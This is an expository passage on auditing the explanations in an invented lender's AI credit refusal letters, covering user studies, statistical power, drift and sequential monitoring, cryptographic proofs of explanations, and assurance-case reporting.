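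### Where explanations helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent case of explanations helping people use AI advice. Participants answered LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers chose questions so that the advice was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the advice got 48.5% right. Those who also saw the model's explanation got 72.5% right, which was better than the AI alone. They still corrected only 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the advice. People given explanations written by human experts, taken from an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, got only 55.5% right. Each group had just 20 people.

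The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same but made people more confident.

The contrast may arise because a reader can check a verbal argument against the question. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely improve joint decisions because they don't help people verify the answer. If that is right, an explanation that points to two overdrafts on a bank statement might help a loan officer, because he can look them up. An applicant can't check a claim about how a credit model weighs her card balances, so it might not help her.

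Explanations have helped in other settings too. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that explanations improved people's performance and understanding when they worked with a program that searches for the best settings for a process, with no sign of over-reliance. In medicine, one study cited in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experts. So neither an assessor nor a lender can assume in advance whether an explanation will help.

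### Contesting a decision

The EU's Court of Justice requires explanations that let people contest decisions, and none of the tests above directly measures that ability. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information on which someone can base a demand to revoke a decision. Contestability therefore concerns whether a lender should have refused an applicant, not how she could get approved next time.

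An explanation may help someone improve a future application without helping her contest the decision already made. "With £4,000 more income, we would have approved the loan" shows the applicant what to aim for, but not whether the lender recorded her income wrongly. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds that counterfactuals, LIME and another common method, Anchors, are of limited value for contesting decisions.

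The lender's assessor could test this by planting errors. She would add a missed payment that never happened to some fictional applicants' files at the lender, then give each volunteer one applicant's bank records and refusal letter. Volunteers would decide whether to appeal and write down their grounds, and the lender's complaints staff would rule on the appeals without knowing which files she had altered. She would count how many wrongful refusals the volunteers got reversed and how many sound refusals they challenged, because if a letter prompted everyone to appeal, they would challenge every wrongful refusal even if the letter hadn't helped them recognise the errors.

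The result would depend on the complaints staff as well as the letter. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) treats the lack of an explanation as one of several barriers to a successful challenge, along with missing evidence, unrealistic standards and the absence of any remedy. If appeals failed, the assessor would have to read them to find out whether the volunteers had missed the error or the staff had ignored it.

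### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking applicants whether they found the letter clear would take much less work. Suh and colleagues found that many papers did something like this, with questions such as "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Other papers asked people to compare the new method with an obviously worse one. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) uses a more careful version, in which people read two pieces of feedback on a loan application and choose the more useful one. That measures preference, which matters if the lender wants people to read its letters, but people can prefer a letter that misleads them.

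People's ratings of an explanation may not show how useful it is. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", then checked whether people predicted better after explanations they rated highly. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there may have been no relationship. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people judging the fat content of meals caught more of the AI's errors when it showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients, yet they preferred the lists and trusted them more.

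Trust is an especially bad measure because more trust is not always better. A lender could raise trust by writing more warmly, and applicants would then be less likely to challenge a wrongful refusal. Stated trust can also differ from behaviour. Clinicians in one study expressed doubts about an AI's advice and then followed it. To measure how much people rely on advice, an assessor can record their decisions before and after they see it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) does this by counting how often people switch to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it.

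Objective measures can also mislead if they are not sensitive enough. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people the patterns in a language model's failures. The teaching showed no benefit when measured by the joint accuracy of people and model, but it did when people were tested directly on whether they could anticipate the model's errors.

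### Participants, comparison groups and placebos

The best participants for C3 would be people the lender has refused, but they are hard to recruit, and some already know from experience what the lender objects to. The assessor therefore recruits adult volunteers whose ages, education and credit histories resemble those of refused applicants. Suh and colleagues criticise studies that use students in place of the intended users. They also found that 13 of 128 studies didn't report how many people took part. Volunteers may try less hard than someone who needs a loan, so the assessor pays a bonus for correct predictions, as Palod and colleagues did.

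Using language models in place of people would be cheaper still. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) replaced the participants in five published studies with 14 models and checked whether the models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had. The results leaned towards agreement for every model, though they were uncertain on some tasks. A correct ranking would help the lender choose between two draft letters, but it wouldn't settle C3, which depends on how much the letter helps people. Kenny and colleagues don't want models to replace user tests.

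The assessor randomly assigns people to two groups. Both see the same application and refusal, but only one group gets the letter. If the other group didn't see the application, the assessor would credit the letter with everything people could have learned from the application. She also chooses altered applications so that the model approves half of them, because otherwise people could do well by always answering "still refused".

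A letter might help simply because it makes people feel informed or pay more attention. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reviews studies that used sham systems to detect such effects. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people worked faster and better with a sham AI, even when the researchers told them to expect it to perform poorly.

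The equivalent here is a placebo letter, with the same length and tone as the real one but three reasons picked at random. If people predict equally well with either letter, the real reasons add nothing. The test still needs a group with no letter, because false reasons may mislead people, and the real letter could then beat the placebo while being no better than no letter at all. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder for them to judge how well a system performed.

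### The result on C3

In the invented case, the assessor and the lender still have to define "better". They agree before the study that C3 is met if the 95% interval for the difference between the groups lies entirely above zero. To save money, they recruit 200 people per group, ask each for one prediction, and leave out the placebo letter.

Of the 200 people with the letter, 128 predict correctly, or 64%. Of the 200 without it, 116 do, or 58%. The interval for the difference is

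0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36/200 + 0.58 × 0.42/200)

This runs from about −3.5 to 15.5 percentage points. It includes zero, so C3 is not shown.

The letter may still help. The data are compatible with a gain of 15 points, which would be impressive, and also with slight harm. The study was simply too small to distinguish between them. If the true gain is 6 points, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it is

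(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.06² ≈ 1,030

With 200 people per group, the chance was only about 23%. The study could reliably have detected only a gain of about 14 points, and earlier research gave little reason to expect one that large. In an experiment on predicting blood alcohol levels described by Kenny and colleagues, people who had trained with counterfactual explanations were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 59.0% for those without explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this mistake by using a small pilot to calculate how many people they needed.

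A new study wouldn't necessarily need 2,060 people, because each could make several predictions. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so ten answers are worth fewer than ten people. If the correlation between them is 0.2, they are worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 3.6

independent answers, and about 290 people per group would be enough. The assessor would have to draw on many different applications, or the result might depend on a few easy ones. She should also start afresh instead of adding people to the first 400 until the interval clears zero, which would give the lender the same kind of unplanned second chance that she refused it on C1.

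The lender might do better to spend the money on improving the letters first. Adding a counterfactual that the assessor has checked against the model would give people the information they need to predict what would change the decision. This could produce a larger gain, which a smaller study could detect. That study would support a claim about the new letters only. The lender has no adequate evidence that the letters sent between January and March helped anyone make this prediction.

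## Monitoring after the assessment

The assessor's results cover only letters the lender sent between January and March. Later events cannot change those results, but the lender will want to quote them in April, when it has a new model.

The lender can't meet C4 yet, because C4 requires C1 to C3 to hold after each retraining. The letters failed C1, and the study was too small to show that C3 holds. Monitoring is still worthwhile because it can show whether C2 holds after the next retraining, and whether the letters stay correct once the lender has fixed the fault that made them fail C1.

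Several kinds of change can make an old conclusion untrue of new letters:

- **A new model version.** The lender retrains its credit model every quarter and knows when it does so. The supplier of its language model might replace that model without telling anyone.
- **Changed instructions or tools.** If the lender tells the language model to explain each recommendation in one sentence, the model may leave out the reason that decided the case, although its parameters are the same as before.
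- **Different users.** A price-comparison website might start sending the lender much younger applicants, who may not understand a letter that the volunteers for C3 understood.
- **Different data.** du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, imagine a credit model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new credit provider then runs a marketing check on the whole population. Everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's risk has changed. A letter that blamed recent enquiries would be faithful to the model, but the applicant would have done nothing to cause them.

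### Validity conditions and the timing of reviews

Brundage and colleagues propose timing reviews according to how fast the thing under review changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas, such as governance and incident handling, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an accident would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor whatever changes fastest, including settings and the live system's behaviour, and alert the auditors when the system no longer matches what they certified. The timing should probably also depend on the possible harm and the AI Assurance Level.

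For the invented lender, the validity conditions might look like this:

| Condition | How a breach comes to light | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The credit model is the one assessed | Its fingerprint changes | C1, C2 and C3 |
| The reference score, letter templates and approval threshold are unchanged | The change record, or fingerprints of the settings files | C1 and C2, and C3 if the wording changed |
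| Applicants resemble those from January to March | The mix of inputs or reasons shifts | C2 and C3 |
| The inputs keep their meaning | A notice from the credit bureau, or a jump in one input | C2 |
| Staff do not edit letters by hand | The editing log | C1 |

After a breach, the letters may still be accurate, but the old tests are no longer evidence that they are. Brundage and colleagues would therefore flag or downgrade a certificate until someone has reviewed the change. They would also accept certificates that expire after a set time, which are easier to run, but the expiry date isn't tied to when the lender changes its system. They point to aviation, where an organisation must apply to have its approval amended if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

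It is difficult to decide which changes matter. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues say that there is no consensus on thresholds for AI, where updates are frequent and behaviour may change gradually. They want companies to tell auditors about changes in advance, and they warn auditors not to over-react. If correcting a comma in a letter suspended the certificate, the lender would soon stop making such corrections or stop recording them.

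C4 may be too strict. C1 and C2 are quick to repeat, but C3 needs about 580 volunteers even if each makes ten predictions, or 2,320 a year for four models. The lender and the assessor could agree to repeat C3 only when the letters' wording or the usual reasons change. They should amend C4 openly and before the next test, for the same reason they fixed the criteria in advance.

### The provider's own monitoring and outside retesting

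According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, EU law requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still complies. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the risk. The provider's monitoring plan forms part of the technical documentation, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for it. Financial institutions can build the monitoring into the internal systems that financial services law already requires, if this gives equivalent protection.

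Article 72 of the EU AI Act sets no interval between checks and doesn't require an outsider to make them. It covers only the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 13, on transparency to deployers, but not Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation. A lender could therefore comply with Article 72 without checking whether its letters give the right reasons for its decisions.

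It is also unclear how soon Article 72 will matter. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement to December 2027 as covering obligations in Chapter III of the Act, whereas Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Even if the duty to monitor already applies, it can have little effect until the requirements to be monitored apply too.

American accountants are offering AI assurance that includes scheduled testing by outsiders. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a joint product in October 2026. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Desai says that it combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on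 a company's controls over matters such as security, with certification under a standard called AIUC-1, including quarterly retesting.

AIUC-1 certification for AI agents involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists customer data, security and safety among the areas AIUC-1 covers. Passing would show that an agent is hard to trick or misuse, but not that it explains its decisions truthfully.

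A quarterly schedule suits risks that change regardless of what the company does, such as new ways of tricking an agent. For the lender, the value of a quarterly test depends on its timing. If the assessor tests the model a week before each retraining, most of the roughly 3,000 letters from every model go out before anyone has tested it. If a fault starts at a random time, the next test comes six or seven weeks later on average, after the lender has sent about 1,500 more letters. Testing just after each retraining would cost the same and catch faults in the new model much sooner.

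### Checking that the model in use is the one assessed

The simplest way for an assessor to detect a new model is to keep a copy of the one she tested and go on comparing its scores with the lender's, as she did during the assessment. Each week she runs a random sample of recent applications on her copy. The lender scored these applications before she picked them, so it couldn't have recognised them as tests and treated them differently.

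A few detailed scores are enough, but she needs more applications if she can see only approvals and refusals. If two models disagree on 2% of applications, for example, she needs 149 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement, by the same calculation she used for C1. She should compare her results with the decisions applicants received, because a lender could use a new model to make decisions while recording the old one's scores.

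*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes a way to test whether a classifier treats groups alike. The auditor takes cases from a fixed pool one at a time and tries to reach a reliable decision with as few as possible, using statistics that depend on how much of the output is visible. The same approach could help a transparency assessor who has to pay for each query.

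The lender's language model is harder to identify because its answers vary from run to run. Suppose the assessed version recommends refusal in 30% of 400 runs, and the version in use now does so in 36% of another 400. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 12.5 percentage points. This includes zero, so the two could be the same model.

A cryptographic commitment lets outsiders detect an announced change of model without holding a copy of the model. The lender publishes a string that is tied to one model, like the fingerprint on the model card, but reveals nothing about the parameters. When the lender retrains the model, it has to publish a new string, so everyone can see that the old test results no longer apply. A dishonest lender could leave the old string in place and use another model. To rule that out, the lender would have to prove with each decision that it had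 used the committed model.

### Proving that an explanation came from the model

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that supplies such proofs for explanations. The paper starts from the conflict of interest between a bank and an applicant it refuses. The applicant could use an honest explanation to show discrimination in court, so the bank has a reason to give her one she can't contest. Because the model is secret, the bank could make decisions with one model and explain them with another. It could also adjust the attribution method's settings until the reasons look harmless. An applicant might expose this by comparing many decisions and explanations, but she has only her own.

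*ExpProof* uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which someone can show that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data. It works as follows:

1. The bank commits to its model. It also commits to the settings for LIME, the attribution method, or publishes them.
2. The applicant submits her data and a random number.
3. The bank combines her number with a secret one that it committed to earlier, and uses the result to generate slightly altered copies of her application. Neither side can choose the copies, so the bank can't pick ones that lead to a convenient explanation.
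4. The bank runs the model on the copies and fits LIME's simple model to the outputs. It sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that it carried out these steps with the committed model.
5. Her software checks the proof without seeing the model.

Proofs of this kind are slow to produce, so Yadav and colleagues looked for shortcuts. For example, the bank only has to prove that the fitted model is very close to the best possible one, which takes less work than proving every step of the fitting.

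With 300 altered copies, the bank's server took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof for a neural network, and the applicant took about 0.12 seconds to check it. A variant that first looks for the nearest application with the opposite outcome took almost five minutes per proof. At a minute and a half per proof, the invented lender's 12,000 refusals a year would take 300 hours of computing, which is feasible. But the networks in these experiments had only two layers of 16 units, and the tree-based models had five or six trees. A real credit model may have thousands of trees, and the proof has to cover running the model on every altered copy.

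The proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly, but LIME can still give unfaithful explanations. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a bank could train its model to make biased decisions but produce innocent-looking explanations. Preventing this would require a further proof about the training. In the lender's case, much of an applicant's data comes from a credit bureau, so she may not know whether the lender used the right payment record. The proof also covers LIME's numbers but not the sentences in the lender's letter, so somebody still has to test C1.

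An assessor who can rerun a few applications each week gets most of the protection that proofs offer, with much less effort. Proofs are more useful when a company won't let any outsider hold its model, or when applicants have no reason to trust the assessor.

### A drift index for the reasons in letters

Letters can also change while the model stays the same, because the applicants change. Banks have long watched for this in their credit models. They can't compare predicted defaults with real ones until the loans have run for a set period, such as 12 months, so in the meantime they check whether current customers still resemble those they built the model on. The usual measure is the population stability index. If a category's share was q before and is p now, then

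index = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

where the sum covers all categories. By custom, a value under 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and more than 0.25 a substantial one, as *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) explains.

The assessor can apply the index to letters by grouping them by the first reason listed in each. In the invented case, 30% of letters listed income first between January and March, 40% listed debt and 30% listed payment history. In the next quarter, the shares were 20%, 45% and 35%.

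| First reason | Before | After | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Debt | 40% | 45% | 0.006 |
| Payment history | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |

The index is about 0.054, so there is no alert. But the shift is not due to chance, because chance alone would give an average index of only about 0.001 with 3,000 letters in each quarter. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the customary thresholds are hard to justify statistically, but that with samples this large a significance test will flag changes too small to matter.

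Small samples cause the opposite problem. If the lender calculated the index every working day from about 48 letters, it would exceed 0.1 on roughly one day in ten even if nothing had changed. Results near a threshold are also unreliable. In the simulation study, a change chosen to give an index of about 0.25 produced a value below that cut-off in 27.5% of the simulated samples.

More importantly, the index can't show whether the reasons are true. Suppose a programming error sends every applicant the reasons meant for somebody else. The share of letters citing each reason stays the same, so the index is zero, although many letters are wrong. The index could also rise above 0.25 while every letter was faithful, for example because the lender had started advertising to low-income students. An alert is a reason to repeat C2 on recent refusals, but the assessor can't treat the lack of an alert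 as evidence for C4.

### A test that can run after every letter

To monitor C1, somebody has to keep comparing letters with logs. If the assessor repeats an ordinary statistical test each week until one signals a problem, a false alarm becomes likely. When each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 52 independent tests have a 93% chance of at least one. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) repeated a standard test on successive batches of data and found that it raised false alarms far more often than its nominal rate. When they made each successive test stricter to compensate, it usually took longer than their own method to detect real problems.

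Their method treats the audit as a series of bets. They use it to test whether a model treats two groups differently, but an assessor can also use it to monitor errors in the lender's letters. She starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that more than 5% of the letters are wrong. She multiplies the stake by 2.9 for each wrong letter she finds and by 0.9 for each correct one, and she raises an alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

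If the next letter has a probability p of being wrong, the average multiplier is

2.9p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 + 2p

At p = 5% this is 1, and below 5% it is less than 1. So if the lender meets the limit, the stake doesn't grow on average, however long she plays. Suppose she stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, and this happens with probability r. Her average stake is then at least 20r, since a stake can't be negative. The average can't exceed the 1 she started with, so r is at most 1/20, or 5%. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole sequence of letters, so she can check the stake after each one and stop whenever she likes.

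If four of the first ten letters are wrong, the stake is

2.9⁴ × 0.9⁶ ≈ 37.6

in whatever order the errors came, and she has raised the alarm. Three wrong letters at the very start would be enough, since 2.9³ is about 24.4. The guarantee doesn't require the letters to be independent, but the chance that the next one is wrong must be at most 5% whatever has happened so far. A faulty template that spoils a whole batch would break that condition, and the assessor would want an alarm then anyway.

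The multipliers determine which problems she can find. Those used here work best against an error rate of 14.5%. If the true rate is 20%, she raises the alarm after about 27 letters on average. At 10%, she needs about 300. At 7%, the stake tends to shrink, and she will most probably never raise an alarm, even though the lender is over the limit. Multipliers of 1.4 and 0.979 would work much better at 7%, but she would need to check 800 letters or more. Chugg and colleagues adjust the size of the bet after each result instead of committing to one size.

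A long run of correct letters also makes the test slow to raise an alarm. After 100 of them, the stake is about 0.00003, and it would take 13 wrong letters in a row to reach 20. The assessor should therefore restart the stake at 1 whenever the lender retrains the model. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so to keep the total chance under 5% for a year with four models, she would raise the threshold from 20 to 80. It would then take five wrong letters in the first ten to trigger an alarm, instead of four.

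A stake that never reaches the threshold doesn't show that the lender meets C1, because C1 puts the burden of proof on the lender and this monitor puts it on the assessor. She can reverse the bet by starting another stake at 1 and multiplying it by 1.04 for each correct letter and 0.24 for each wrong one. If the error rate is 5% or more, this stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so if it reaches 20, the new model's letters have met C1. Reaching 20 takes 77 letters if none are wrong, or 114 if one is. The fixed samples needed only 59 and 93, but with the bet she can continue after an error without giving the lender an unfair second chance.

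The same approach works for C2, which allows 10% of refusals to fail. Multiplying by 1.9 for each failure and 0.9 for each pass gives an average factor of 1 when exactly 10% of refusals fail. A program can do this monitoring on its own because it only has to rerun the model. C3 can't be monitored automatically because checking it requires people.

### Responding to an alarm

A lender that monitors too much may end up ignoring the results. If it tests 30 inputs every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 18 false alarms a year. With perhaps one real fault in that time, staff will learn that most alarms are false. Stricter thresholds help. In the betting test, raising the threshold from 20 to 100 cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1% and requires only about one and a half times as many letters to detect a real problem. Giving different alarms different consequences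 also helps. A shift in the stability index might lead the lender to repeat C2 within the month, while an alarm on C1 would lead it to stop sending letters that nobody has read.

Monitoring also means that people outside the lender may handle applicants' financial records all year instead of once. The assessor can limit this, because the stability index requires only the number of letters in each category, and the betting test only whether each letter was right. If the lender's staff did the comparisons, they could send her these results without names, but she would have to trust the staff. As a reasonable compromise, she could pick the letters at random and recheck a few of them on the lender's premises.

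Privacy can also limit what monitoring shows. To find out whether wrong letters go mostly to one ethnic group, the assessor would need data on ethnicity, which lenders usually can't use in their credit models and may not collect. Monitoring under Article 72 excludes sensitive operational data from police forces and other law-enforcement bodies that use AI, so providers may learn least about some of the systems that affect people most seriously.

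The lender is responsible for the letters, so it should also name a person with the authority to halt them, and a deputy for when that person is away. An alarm on C1 shows that something is probably wrong but not when it began, so the lender has to search the logs for the earliest affected letter and then write to everyone who received a false reason. The assessor is responsible for her conclusion, so she has to mark it as suspended until she has investigated the cause. Both should receive the alarm at the same time, because a lender that received it alone could reset the monitor and carry on. If the cause lies in the language model, only its supplier may be able to fix it, so the lender's contract should require the supplier to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available.

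The assessor shouldn't run the monitor, or she will be judging her own work at the next assessment. The lender can run it while she checks that it works. She could start a test copy of the monitor with a stake of 1, feed it three wrong letters in a row, and see whether the right person finds out and what he does next.

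## Reaching and reporting a conclusion

While the lender sets up its monitor, the assessor still has to report on the letters it sent between January and March. The letters failed C1 and met C2, the study for C3 was too small to be conclusive, and C4 has to wait for later models. She can't average these results, because a false reason in one letter is still false even if other letters name influential inputs. She needs an argument for how each result bears on the lender's claim.

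### Setting out the argument

An assurance case is a written argument that engineers often draw in Goal Structuring Notation. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines the notation's parts. A goal is a claim that needs justifying, a strategy is a way to divide the goal into smaller claims, a solution is evidence for one of those claims, and an assumption is a condition taken as true.

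The invented lender's main claim is that its decisions are transparent to refused applicants. The strategy is to argue that this claim is true if the lender meets criteria C1 to C4. The evidence is the 59 letters, the 100 refusals and the study of 400 volunteers, and one assumption is that the lender has listed every model it uses. The strategy deserves as much scrutiny as the evidence, because a lender could meet all four criteria and still not be transparent if the criteria omit something applicants need.

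Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable outline for finding such gaps. To argue that a model is interpretable enough for its purpose, a developer has to support three claims:

- The method is right: it gives the type of explanation people need and is faithful enough to the model.
- The context is right: the explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time, in a setting where they can use it.
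- The format is right: that audience can understand it.

The lender's criteria cover the method (C1 and C2) and the format (C3), but not timing. A true and clear letter is little use for challenging a refusal if it arrives after the complaints deadline. The assessor could have checked timing from the dates in the log, and should propose it as a criterion next time.

Ward and Habli try their pattern on a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan into a map of the tissues, and another makes a diagnosis from the map. Clinicians can see the map, and the two steps resemble how they work. Ward and Habli consider this explanation faithful by definition because the steps are the system's real structure. That is true of the steps, but nobody has explained what happens inside either network. The argument that clinicians understand the map also relies on their familiarity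 with such maps rather than on a test like C3. An assessor can use the pattern to identify which claims need evidence, but she still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

Most assurance cases concern safety. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) extends them to ethical claims and suggests that Ward and Habli's pattern might work for those claims too. But a good argument about explanations supports only part of a wider claim. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods help to show that a medical system is safe but aren't enough on their own. Likewise, the lender couldn't use faithful letters to show that its credit model is fair.

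### Recording doubts

Engineers call a reason to doubt an assurance case a defeater. For example, possible turbulence higher up is a defeater for the claim that a drone is safe to fly in the current wind. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that people record such doubts inconsistently. It proposes a standard card stating who raised the doubt and how, which version of the system it concerns, where it applies and why it matters. The card also records any response, the remaining risk and what should reopen the question. People keep cards for the doubts they dismiss, with their reasons, so that a later reviewer can disagree. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested them with users.

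Suppose someone suspects that the lender turns down some applicants with a model it hasn't disclosed. The assessor would write on the card that she compared the refusals in the lender's main database with the model's logs and obtained a signed statement that the list of models was complete. The remaining risk is a refusal that appears in neither record. She would reopen the question if an applicant complained about such a refusal.

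Under the strict rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), if nobody can confirm or refute a doubt about a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it remain unsupported. This gives the lender another reason to narrow its claim, because a hidden model would undermine a conclusion about "our decisions" but not one about letters from the main credit model.

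### Confirmation bias

People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so they may look only for evidence in its favour. In 2004–05, contractors produced a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, describes a large amount of paperwork in which the aircraft was declared safe when it manifestly was not. He lists the safety case's faults, including "prior assumptions of safety" and audits that covered only process. His inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

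*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the engineer Nancy Leveson has made similar criticisms of safety cases in general. In *NYTimes* (2014), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, she argues that a required process avoids the problem because nobody chooses which information to give the regulator. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write them only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

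Fixed procedures have also failed before. Graydon and Holloway (2016) write in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that Britain adopted safety cases after a committee found in the 1970s that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were soon out of date. Explanation methods change faster than factories did, so a mandatory procedure for testing them would probably become outdated too.

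A better remedy is to keep the argument and appoint someone to attack it. Barrett and colleagues want challengers from outside the company who are explicitly asked to find flaws. For the lender, the challenger could be a consumer group that advises refused applicants. Setting the criteria in advance also helps, because the evidence can then count against the lender, as it did on C1. But the strategy and the assumptions can still reflect wishful thinking, so the challenger should start with those.

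### Expressing confidence as a number

Some engineers estimate the probability that each part of an assurance case is true and combine the estimates into one figure. Barrett and colleagues did this for a small part of an argument that an AI system wouldn't help cyberattackers. If all seven components must be true, and they are independent, then

overall confidence = p⁷

where p is the confidence in each component. To reach 95% overall, each component needs about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures, particularly for judgements about the future.

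Graydon and Holloway make a more basic objection, that the figures' apparent rigor is unjustified. They examined 12 techniques and, for nine of them, found examples that gave implausible results. In one example, cutting confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from about 89% to 86%.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that nobody should calculate a figure for an argument that fails on logic. Their method checks the reasoning first, then deals with doubts, and estimates probabilities last. An argument whose list of hazards is almost certainly incomplete would never reach the final stage. They also no longer recommend their earlier formulas for general use, including the multiplication above, because the result shrinks as an argument grows, almost regardless of the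 argument's quality.

Supporters of using numbers point out that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways. This is a good reason to use numbers when comparing arguments or deciding where to look for more evidence, but a weaker reason to publish an overall figure, because the inputs are still personal judgements and most readers will see only the result.

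The lender's assessor should therefore publish the result of each test separately. The 95% in C1 means that a lender whose letters are inaccurate has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that the letters have a 95% probability of being accurate. Requiring a lender to pass every test preserves this limit. A lender that falls short on even one criterion has at most a 5% chance of passing them all, because it would have to pass the test for that criterion.

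Good lenders pay for this protection. Suppose a lender's true error rate on C1 is 1%, its true failure rate on C2 is 4%, and its letters improve people's predictions by 6 percentage points. It deserves to pass all three tests, but with the samples used here, and independent results, its chance of doing so is

0.55 × 0.63 × 0.23 ≈ 8%

The assessor therefore can't infer from the missed criteria that the lender's letters are generally bad.

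### Which failures are material

According to the assurance standard ISAE 3000, a misstatement is material if it could plausibly influence decisions that the intended readers base on the information. Small misstatements can be material when taken together. The threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance because it depends on what readers need, not on how thoroughly the assessor checked.

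The standard contains no formula for combining criteria. In its example, a hospital emergency department meets three criteria for value for money and narrowly misses a fourth, and the assessor has to judge whether the department is good value overall.

In the lender's case, a misspelt street name wouldn't change anyone's decision. The letter that gave low income as the reason instead of card balances could, because its recipient might look for a better-paid job when paying down her cards would help her more. That error matters to her, but an assessor reporting on about 3,000 letters also has to consider how common such errors are. The assessor and the lender agreed in advance to use the 5% limit in C1 for this.

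Errors can be material even when they fall within the percentage limit. Ten wrong letters in 3,000 would be well within it, but the assessor should still treat them as material if someone at the lender had altered them to hide the effect of applicants' postcodes. Under the standard, she should consider whether a misstatement was intentional, whether it breaks the law and how many people it affects.

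### The forms a conclusion can take

ISAE 3000 is still the standard for assurance on matters other than company accounts and sustainability (IAASB, *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet*, 2025). The form of the conclusion depends on what the assessor found and on whether any problem is pervasive, meaning that it extends beyond particular aspects of the information, affects a large share of it, or is fundamental to understanding it.

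| What the assessor finds | Conclusion | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| No material misstatement | Unmodified, or unqualified | "In our opinion…" |
| A material misstatement that is not pervasive | Qualified | "Except for…" |
| A material and pervasive misstatement | Adverse | "Does not present fairly…" |
| Missing evidence that could matter, but not pervasively | Qualified | "Except for the possible effects of…" |
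| Missing evidence that could matter pervasively | Disclaimer | "We do not express a conclusion…" |

The wording of an unmodified conclusion also depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the assessor makes a positive statement: "In our opinion, the letters met C2 in all material respects." With limited assurance, she writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the letters didn't meet C2. She must also explain that she did less work and that the assurance is substantially lower, and she usually describes her procedures in more detail.

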